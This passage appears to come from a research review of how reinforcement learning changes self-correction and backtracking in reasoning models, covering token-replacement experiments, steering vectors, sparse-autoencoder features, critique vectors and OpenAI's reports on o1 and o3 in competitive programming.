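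Failure in a fixed number of tries also doesn't prove that a model could never solve a problem. Unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so a correct solution could still appear with more samples. Because pass@k scores only final answers, it counts a solution that was right from the start the same as one the model corrected along the way. It therefore doesn't show whether training improved the first derivation or the revision.

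### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared the models more directly by letting a trained model choose some of the tokens in its base model's responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and an outcome reward, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They drew 16 responses per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce this gain by changing how the base model generated text, without changing its weights.

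| Change to the base model's text | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | – |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | none |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| The trained model's first choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
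| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | none |
| The trained model on its own | 19.32% | 100% |

Power sampling tests whether sharpening the base model's distribution is enough to explain the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues raised the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models. On AIME, it did no better than always taking the base model's most probable next token.

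So on hard problems, the base model's most probable responses are often wrong, and making them more frequent doesn't help. An outcome reward can reinforce a right answer even when the base model gives it a low probability. This fits the pass@k results if the base model could already produce the right answers but didn't give them higher probabilities than wrong ones. The test isn't conclusive, though, because power sampling is hard to do well on long responses. It raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition.

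The token replacement worked much better. At each step, both models computed probabilities for the next token from the same text. If their most probable tokens differed, the software used the trained model's. If the tokens matched, it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet accuracy reached 18.44%. The same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain on MATH-500 across the three model pairs, which included a Llama model.

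The 90.5% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the base model's own tokens were kept only where the trained model had the same first choice. The combined text was therefore never far from what the trained model would have written. The 4% figure is more informative because it shows how seldom the two models' first choices differ. It still amounts to about 250 tokens in a typical response, and each replacement changes the text that both models continue from. Responses with replacements averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

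### The opening and the later choices

Every response with replacements began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and then letting it continue on its own recovered 35% of the gain. Part of this recovery may come from keeping the base model on task. In about 43% of these responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the format of the chat instead of solving the problem. The tone of "Alright" may therefore explain only part of the recovery, by putting the model into a better way of reasoning.

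The 35% figure is also uncertain. The longer opening "Alright, I" is closer to what the trained model writes, but it gave an accuracy of only 11.61%. In repeated tests, the unaltered base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

With the same opening, the later replacements added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own first choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit from these replacements came from the trained model's choices.

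Zhang and colleagues examined the replacements in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16 tries. About 75% were changes to ordinary content words, many of them paraphrases. Another 12% involved mathematical formatting. Openings, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up only 2.6%.

These shares measure frequency, which may have little to do with importance. One well-placed "Wait" could matter more than many paraphrases, as one of their examples suggests. The problem asks how many pairs of integers (*x*, *y*) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The solutions form two families, and the response added their 51 and 67 pairs to get 118. The base model's next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The response then checked whether the families overlap, found that (0, 0) belongs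 to both, and corrected the answer to 117.

The base model wrote most of that check itself, so it could do the work, but in 16 tries without help it never gave 117. This is a plausible case of training making a model more likely to use a checking skill that the base model already had. It doesn't prove that "Wait" was the decisive token, because the response contained 83 other borrowed tokens.

In another example, a borrowed "Wait" did not correct the error. The response relied on an unjustified assumption that a rhombus's diagonals lay along the axes. The "Wait" was followed by a question about whether this was necessarily true, but the rest of the response still relied on the assumption and reached a wrong answer. The trained model also failed this problem in all 16 tries.

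The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its predictions most. A simple classifier using only the base model's probabilities could locate the positions where the two models' predictions differed most, scoring about 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the base model lacked a good choice at those points, so applying power sampling at such positions didn't help, and neither did inserting fixed words at similar ones.

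Mixing the models also bears on the pass@k dispute. At 256 tries per problem, the responses with replacements solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the base model could be. Accuracy can therefore improve without a loss of coverage, and the trained model's pass@256 understates the value of the choices it has learned. The comparison does favor the mixture, which uses more computation because both models have to run at every step.

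### When "Wait" helps and when it hurts

Because the trained model wrote "Wait" so often, Zhang and colleagues tried inserting the word into the base model's text whenever the model started a new section right after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 30.0% to 20.8%. When they inserted "Wait" only where it was already among the base model's five most probable tokens, accuracy still fell to 6.25%. Combining "Wait" with an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.26%.

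In *Self-Correction Bench*, by contrast, adding "Wait" sharply raised accuracy, but the word always came right after a planted error. Zhang and colleagues' rule responded to formatting, so it interrupted correct work as readily as faulty work, usually with more of the problem still to solve. Theron's experiment had shown the same drawback on a smaller scale, when low confidence scores led models to abandon correct steps.

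The base model got about 90% of these AIME problems wrong, so most of its responses must have contained a mistake, and the presence of an error can't fully explain the difference. It probably couldn't find or fix many of those mistakes. The planted errors were easier, and most of the models that recovered from them had already been through post-training, unlike Qwen3-4B-Base.

Repeated insertions made the results worse. Under the gentler rule, one "Wait" tended to lead to more, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model averaged nearly six "Wait"s per response, so the number alone was not harmful. Harder problems may have triggered more insertions, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. On the 36 problems that the base model could sometimes solve, responses without an insertion were right 26.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those with at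 least one.

The results suggest that training taught the model to write "Wait" at useful moments and to continue well afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these two skills. They propose keeping only the reflective replacements, at the positions the trained model chose, and comparing them with a rule that inserts such words equally often. That would be a much better test of whether timing matters. Steering experiments address the same question by changing the network's internal activations.

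### Where the backtracking goes

A model can also learn to backtrack at better moments without backtracking more. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, found signs of this in a model that already wrote long traces. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating R1, on physics problems whose answers a program could check. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another to imitate correct traces from a larger Qwen model.

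They then collected 100 traces for each of 80 problems from all three models and searched for explicit corrections such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", leaving out vaguer words such as "Hmm". Unlike a count of candidate answers, this search covers corrections made anywhere in the trace.

| Model | Accuracy | Corrections per trace | In right traces | In wrong traces | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
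| Before this training | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 | 7,148 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 7,136 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8,361 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking or the average trace length. But traces with correct answers contained many more corrections than before, and traces with wrong answers contained somewhat fewer. Woodward and colleagues conclude that training shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve and reduced futile loops on the others.

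Part of this shift could arise because training turned many failures into successes, presumably on harder problems where the model already backtracked a lot. If the newly solved attempts contained as many corrections as the average failed attempt had before, the average for right traces would rise from 12.9 to about 17.9 with no change in behaviour. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the rise to 20.6. It wouldn't explain the drop in wrong traces, so it seems likely that training did shift some corrections from wrong traces to right ones, but fewer than the table suggests. Comparing right traces on the same problem before and after training would give a better estimate.

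Supervised fine-tuning reduced explicit corrections in both right and wrong traces, but raised accuracy on these problems slightly more than reinforcement learning did. Some of the reduction may only be a change of phrasing, if the larger Qwen model phrases corrections in words that the search didn't cover.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did on less familiar problems. On problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 8.8% to 14.4%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 10.1%. On problems from research papers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 19.5%. Keeping the ability to backtrack might have helped the model with unfamiliar problems, but the two versions differed in too many other ways to be sure.

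Woodward and colleagues also examined the errors in the failed traces. On the 20 problems where reinforcement learning improved performance most, failures fell from 1,378 to 480. The remaining failures averaged 0.37 serious factual errors per trace, such as incorrectly recalled physics or misread questions, down from 0.59. Mathematical errors stayed about as common. But the separate model that classified the errors first deleted abandoned attempts and self-corrections from the traces. The fall in factual errors could therefore mean that the trained model recalls physics more accurately, or that it corrects more of its mistakes before they affect the answer.

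## What differs inside the network

A model that writes "Wait" at better moments after training may have learned to detect trouble in its reasoning. Alternatively, the base model's internal activity may already have contained some sign of trouble that the base model didn't act on. Both explanations predict the same text, so researchers have looked inside the networks to distinguish between them.

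### Reading and changing internal activity

Each layer of a transformer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and later layers build on it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector has 1,536 entries. A direction (a fixed pattern across many entries) often corresponds to something recognisable, while a single entry rarely does.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the vector, such as whether the model's current answer is right. If it succeeds, the information is present in the vector, though the model may not use it. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that a probe for correctness may partly detect memorised answers when the test problems were public before the model's training. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a single direction in a very small model that separated reasoning questions from factual ones with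 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%.

A steering vector lets researchers change the activity. They average the activity at moments when the model shows some behaviour, subtract the overall average, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

*v* = (average activity where the behaviour occurs) − (average activity overall)

new activity = old activity + α*v*

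A positive α should make the behaviour more common, and a negative α should make it less common. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tested this on three models distilled from R1. After reading 100 of R1's traces, they chose several behaviours to study, including backtracking, and had GPT-4o label them in 500 traces. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

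A steering experiment shows that pushing a model's activations in some direction can cause a behaviour. The model may normally produce that behaviour in another way, so steering can create the mechanism it seems to reveal. The experiment is also weak evidence of what the direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models, that many quite different vectors had the same effect on behaviour.

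With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the behaviours in advance. It is a small network that learns to express each activity vector as a sum of a few features from a fixed dictionary. Researchers then guess what a feature represents from the text that activates it most, but these guesses often overstate what it represents. Ma and Liang (2026) inserted a few tokens associated with supposed reasoning features into text that contained no reasoning, and 45% to 90% of those features became active (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*). A supposed self-correction feature may therefore respond mainly to the word "wait".

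### A backtracking signal in the base model

The best-known evidence that reasoning training reuses representations already in the base model comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with the model DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's traces. They used GPT-4o to mark where the fine-tuned model backtracked in 300 of its traces, then ran those traces through both models and computed a steering vector from each model's activations.

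The vector had the strongest effect when it came from activity 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The model had not yet written "Wait" at that point.

The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack much more, about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

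This supports the view that the base model already had the signal and training connected it to a behaviour. The signal was not entirely new, because the base model's activity contains a vector that works. But strengthening the signal in the base model did not trigger the behaviour, so training did more than make an existing habit more frequent. On the remainder problem, the base model's activity after the wrong 1 might already differ from its activity after a right answer, without making "wait" any more likely.

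It isn't clear what the base model's vector represents. It does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to be more than a preference for those words. It is active through much of a typical trace, including many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several triggers. Random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, though far less than the vector did.

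The base model was also given traces that the distilled model had written, so its activity may have reflected a hesitant style in that text rather than detecting an error of its own. The result covers one pair of models, from a family whose small base model rarely backtracked in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. The distilled model had learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't directly test reinforcement learning.

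A poor match between directions before and after training also does not prove that training added something new, because a direction can change a lot while the information stays. Nabi compared the small model with a version trained by GRPO. In the trained version, the direction that separated the two kinds of question had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original model's direction, although a probe could still separate the questions perfectly.

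### Confidence and the decision to stop

Low confidence may be one signal that leads a model to backtrack. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion weights. They interrupted each trace after every proposed answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then derived a confidence direction from the difference in activity between high and low ratings.

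Adding this direction just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. Cheng and colleagues also computed a second direction from the difference between final answers and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well but barely changed the model's stated confidence. This suggests that confidence influences whether the model backtracks, while the second direction acts closer to the choice of words.

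The confidence direction could also change how much rechecking a model did. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it after an answer in the middle of a trace, the rest of the trace shrank by 1,323 tokens on average. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens. They chose steering strengths that kept accuracy about the same, so the result doesn't show that steering is harmless in general, but it suggests that much of the rechecking after a first answer is optional. Consistent with this, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, even though the models proposed it about five to nine times.

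Steering the model toward greater confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the loss. Some useful doubt therefore seems to occur early in the trace, where counting candidate answers would often miss it.

Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Without steering, activity along the confidence direction correlated with the decision to stop in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), whose training included reinforcement learning, but not in a distilled version of R1 (0.00). Because the three models differ in many other ways, this comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning is the cause, and Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring the link throughout training. They also caution that a direction that controls backtracking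 under steering may play a smaller part when the model runs normally.

### Steering a base model at chosen moments

If a base model already has the necessary skills, steering it at the right moments should make it perform like the trained model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built a hybrid to test this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026). They used small autoencoders to sort the sentences in each trained model's traces into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token.

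The hybrid then writes one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activity and picks a category.
3. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's activity, and the base model writes the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models the hybrid closed. On MATH500, the results included:

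| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation of R1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
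| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed 11% of the gap, though their detailed scores average closer to 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model adds new ones.

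The hybrids fell below the 76% average for larger models on the two harder sets, where they closed only about half of the gap for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Even with the trained model's guidance, they lacked a good part of what reinforcement learning had added.

The more serious objection is that the trained model still determines when to steer. It runs alongside the base model at every token. Its disagreement with the base model determines where to steer, and its activity determines which vector to use. Knowing when to recheck requires recognizing that the work may be wrong, and a base model that performs well only when a trained model marks the doubtful places may lack that skill. Zhang and colleagues' token replacement has the same limitation.

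Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't supply the answers. That seems right for specific numbers, which a handful of vectors can't encode. But the steering might still turn the base model away from a mistake just before it makes one.

Their control experiments, on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, show that both the timing and the kind of push matter. With random categories at the usual positions, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% normally. With random positions, the larger hybrid closed 28% and the smaller one did worse than its base model.

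Other work supports the distinction between the two kinds of training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which fine-tuning and distillation produced many new attention heads that contributed to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

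The low figure for distilled models has other possible explanations. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for these models. The 2,048-token limit on every model would also hurt a base model that began to imitate R1's long traces. If o1 also learned from example traces before reinforcement learning, the result for QwQ is more relevant, and we may learn little about o1 from the 76% figure.

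### Following features through training

Finding out what changes first requires looking at checkpoints between the start and end of training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on activity from a base model and all its saved training checkpoints. The autoencoder's dictionary stayed fixed, so each feature kept the same direction throughout. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics.

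The changes were small and gradual, and the largest were in about ten features in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

Much of the early gain in measured accuracy was therefore formatting. On one problem, the base model calculated the right answer, 7, but left out the tags that the checker required. The trained model did almost the same arithmetic and added the tags. Du and colleagues scored responses both ways:

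| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Base model, steered with the strengthened features | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Steering matched the trained model mainly by reproducing its format. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that steering improved the reasoning. Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy in any format to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model.

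Du and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already solve problems that it seemed to solve only after reinforcement learning. They found 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when it always chose the most probable next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when they sampled 64 answers per problem.

This is good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely on these problems. But the problems were fairly easy, since the base model solved them on 23.5% of single tries. The result also doesn't test the gains from the longer run, which used a different model. Adding worked examples to the prompt provided similar evidence. It raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% the model reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to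 only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training.

One result fits less well with the idea that training only activates skills the base model already has. Du and colleagues found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. But forcing the same features to be active in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Training may partly teach the model to sustain a calculation over a long trace, which activating the features by a fixed amount can't reproduce.

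### Corrections missing from the trace

A model might correct an error without backtracking in its text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* tested this by inserting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a trace and letting the model continue.

In one case, the error carried through the whole reasoning trace, which ended with the answer $20. The model then gave the correct final answer, $18. On GSM8K problems, models distilled from R1 corrected the error only after the trace 55% to 78% of the time, and within it in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases.

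To explain these silent recoveries, the researchers compared the network's activity when a correct final answer followed an incorrect trace with its activity when a correct answer followed a correct trace. They called the average difference a critique vector. When they translated this vector into the tokens it made more likely, those tokens included "Wait" and "Nope".

Steering with this vector changed how often the models recovered. Qwen3-4B normally reached the right answer on 77% of GSM8K problems with a planted error. Adding the vector raised its accuracy to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered its accuracy to just over 50%. Adding the vector also made models better at finding the wrong step in other people's solutions, by about 5 points on one benchmark, but in some cases it made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions more often.

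A simpler explanation is that the model redoes the calculation when it writes its final answer. Recomputing 3 + 4 gives 7 whether or not the model has noticed the earlier 6. The researchers tried to exclude this by hiding the question, and separately by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", but silent recoveries still occurred. However, a trace can contain enough of the original numbers to redo a sum, and the opening phrase doesn't force a model to rely on the trace. The researchers also found that activity differed between recovered and unrecovered cases with the same kind of corrupted trace. This difference is less likely to reflect only writing style, but recomputing would produce it too.

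The mechanism also seems to matter little in normal use. Without planted errors, at most 1.9% of responses had a wrong trace but a right final answer. On ordinary benchmarks, adding the vector left accuracy unchanged in 7 of 16 comparisons and changed it by −1.0 to +6.6 points in the rest. The largest gain came from solving two more AIME problems.

### Restarts in an ordinary model

Some self-correction appears without reasoning training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering their activations towards something irrelevant. They asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability, for example, while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

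Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved theirs in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 responses.

The activity of 26 autoencoder features differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Removing these features cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts still occurred after they were removed.

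The model doesn't need to detect the steering itself to restart its answer, since reading the off-topic text can be enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to an unsteered copy, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with roughly half when the steering continued.

Instructing the model to stop when it went off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but did not make each restart more successful. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, with no better success per attempt. Both changes therefore strengthened the habit of correcting but not the skill. The experiment shows only that an ordinary model can have this habit for very obvious errors, because a wrong answer about body positions is much easier to recognise than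 a faulty step in a proof.

### Reversals without words

A model can also change its answer without writing any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its activity through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because training varied the number of passes, the final layers can turn the activity after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye recorded the model's leading answer after each of 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions.

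When the model was asked what starfish are, its leading answer was first "fish" and then "echinoderm", which is correct. Such reversals, in which one answer led for at least three passes in a row and the model later settled on another, occurred in 32% of runs. The model's predictions settled sooner when the wrong options were obviously unrelated to the question.

Runs with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy than runs without one, and 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. The comparison can't establish that, since the two kinds of run may have come from different questions. A fairer test would compare accuracy before and after the reversals.

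Their figures also leave the break rate unclear. They report that the model abandoned the wrong option most similar to the question in 72% of reversals, the next most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. These add up to 100%, so the table includes no reversals away from a right answer. Either the model never made one, which seems unlikely, or the table leaves them out.

Still, the model clearly changed its preferred answer partway through its computation, and counting words like "wait" could not have detected this. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers per token, so it has less room for such reversals before each word. But it can carry internal activity forward from one token to the next, and a reasoning model may resolve some uncertainty in that activity before anything appears in the trace.

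## What developers report about their own systems

In late 2024, outsiders had little information about o1 beyond OpenAI's announcement and a few interviews, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the model had to guess how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI has since compared a model used with a hand-built selection procedure to a later model that had learned to check its own work.

### Four guesses about o1

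In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a lecture from that period, Rush and Ritter drew three inferences from one sentence of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning, so the training problems probably had answers that a program could check. It also mentioned a chain of thought, so the extra computation probably went into one stream of text. Finally, it called the process data-efficient, which suggested a limited set of problems. Rush and Ritter then considered four methods that would fit this description.

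The simplest method was guess and check, in which the model writes many traces for each problem, a checker keeps those that end in correct answers, and the model trains on them. This had worked in earlier research and was easy to scale, but Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that it taught a model to plan or to correct itself.

With process rewards, a trained model scores each step of a reasoning trace and steers the model writing it towards better steps. Such scoring had improved results before, but o1 would have to write its steps and evaluate them in the same trace. One of OpenAI's samples looks a little like this, since o1 considers an option and then writes, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm."

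A search-based o1 would have followed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In this approach, a procedure outside the model explores a tree of possible next steps, and the model learns from the branches that succeed. AlphaZero was an impressive precedent, but keeping many partial traces open takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI's comments suggested that o1 did not use this approach.

Learning to correct starts from a failed trace, looks for a correction that leads to the right answer, and trains the model on the whole text, including the mistake. In one version, the training text is a single trace that records an entire tree search, including the dead ends. This would explain o1's behaviour most directly. But Rush and Ritter thought the training was complicated and the evidence limited. They also listed behaviour collapse and distribution shift as risks, both of which Kumar and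 colleagues had encountered.

At the end of the year, opinion was divided on whether o1 used search. Zeng and colleagues treated search as the way to implement o1's thinking. Nathan Lambert had at first guessed that o1 combined process rewards in training with a shallow search at run time. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued instead that o1 generates a single long trace and was trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning on outcomes. He had some evidence from his own work on Tülu 3, an open model. When his team continued reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) well past the point where it was useful, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in a trace.

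Lambert also suggested that OpenAI could have produced its thinking-time curve without any way to make the model think longer, by sampling many responses to each problem, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. That is possible, but OpenAI wrote that it had tested o1 on its "maximal test-time compute setting", so it evidently had some control over how much compute the model used.

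### What OpenAI's researchers said

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said the new training method persuaded him when a model trained with it outscored all his earlier ones. He had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at mathematics, partly with systems built for that purpose. When the new model got stuck, its traces contained remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong." Lightman had not expected a model that only predicts the next token to backtrack. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to get a model to recognise its mistakes or try another approach.

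At a talk that OpenAI hosted in October 2024, Ahmed El-Kishky described error correction as one of several behaviours that emerge from reinforcement learning. By contrast, he said, prompting produces shorter and worse reasoning and gives the developer no real control over it. His colleague Giambattista Parascandolo showed what prompting could do in 2021, using a problem about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 gave the day's total as 46 kilograms, but when asked to think about it, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer of 322. Parascandolo said that such prompting was not robust and that the models couldn't keep it up for long. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so models had little text to learn better reasoning from, and OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning instead.

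El-Kishky's main example was a cipher, in which o1 had to work out a rule from one decoded phrase. It counted letters, tried anagrams and substitutions, and rejected each idea until it found that averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters gives one letter of the message. The pair "oy", letters 15 and 25, gives letter 20, which is T. o1 could easily test each rule by checking whether it reproduced the sample phrase. Prompted revision also works best on problems where ideas are easy to test.

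"Emergent" here means that the researchers did not write the behaviour into the training by hand. The behaviour may still have been present in the base model, which nobody at the talk compared with o1. Training could also have begun with a stage of imitation. OpenAI had said that training a model on its own traces could beat training on traces written by people, but a model could have written the examples for that first stage.

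The guess that o1 uses search at run time now looks wrong. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that tests and improves its solution "over the course of a single sample", with no outside procedure choosing among branches. OpenAI could still have used search during training. Process rewards, another guess, are at least unnecessary, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write long reflective traces without them. OpenAI's statement that it put no direct supervision on gpt-oss's traces also suggests that process rewards are unnecessary.

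Guess and check comes closest to what developers report, although R1-Zero's training also made failed traces less likely instead of just discarding them, as the simple version does. There is little support for learning to correct as the main method, but R1's first stage resembles it because it used selected examples of reflection. o1 may have had something similar.

### Hand-built selection at the 2024 olympiad

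OpenAI's programming paper compares run-time strategies that engineers design with strategies that a model learns. The evidence is unusually good because OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and later gave the same six problems to o3.

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It then built a procedure around the model:

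1. Engineers split each problem into its scored subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote 256 test inputs per subtask, along with programs that checked whether each input was valid.
3. Software ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the programs' failures on the model's test inputs, and their failures on the contest's public examples.
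5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The engineers had tuned the ranking penalties on problems from earlier olympiads. The procedure selects good programs from a very large number of attempts, without having the model revise any of them.

| System | Submissions per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
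| o1-ioi | 50 | random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none | 362 |
| o3, early version | 50 | the 50 with the most test-time compute, of 1,024 | 396 |

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 programs submitted, it scored about 362, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, so the model had written programs good enough for gold but the selection procedure did not pick them out. Selection added 57 points over random submission, about 28% of the 206 points that submitting 10,000 programs added.

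OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, which separates the effect of training from that of selection.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
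| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

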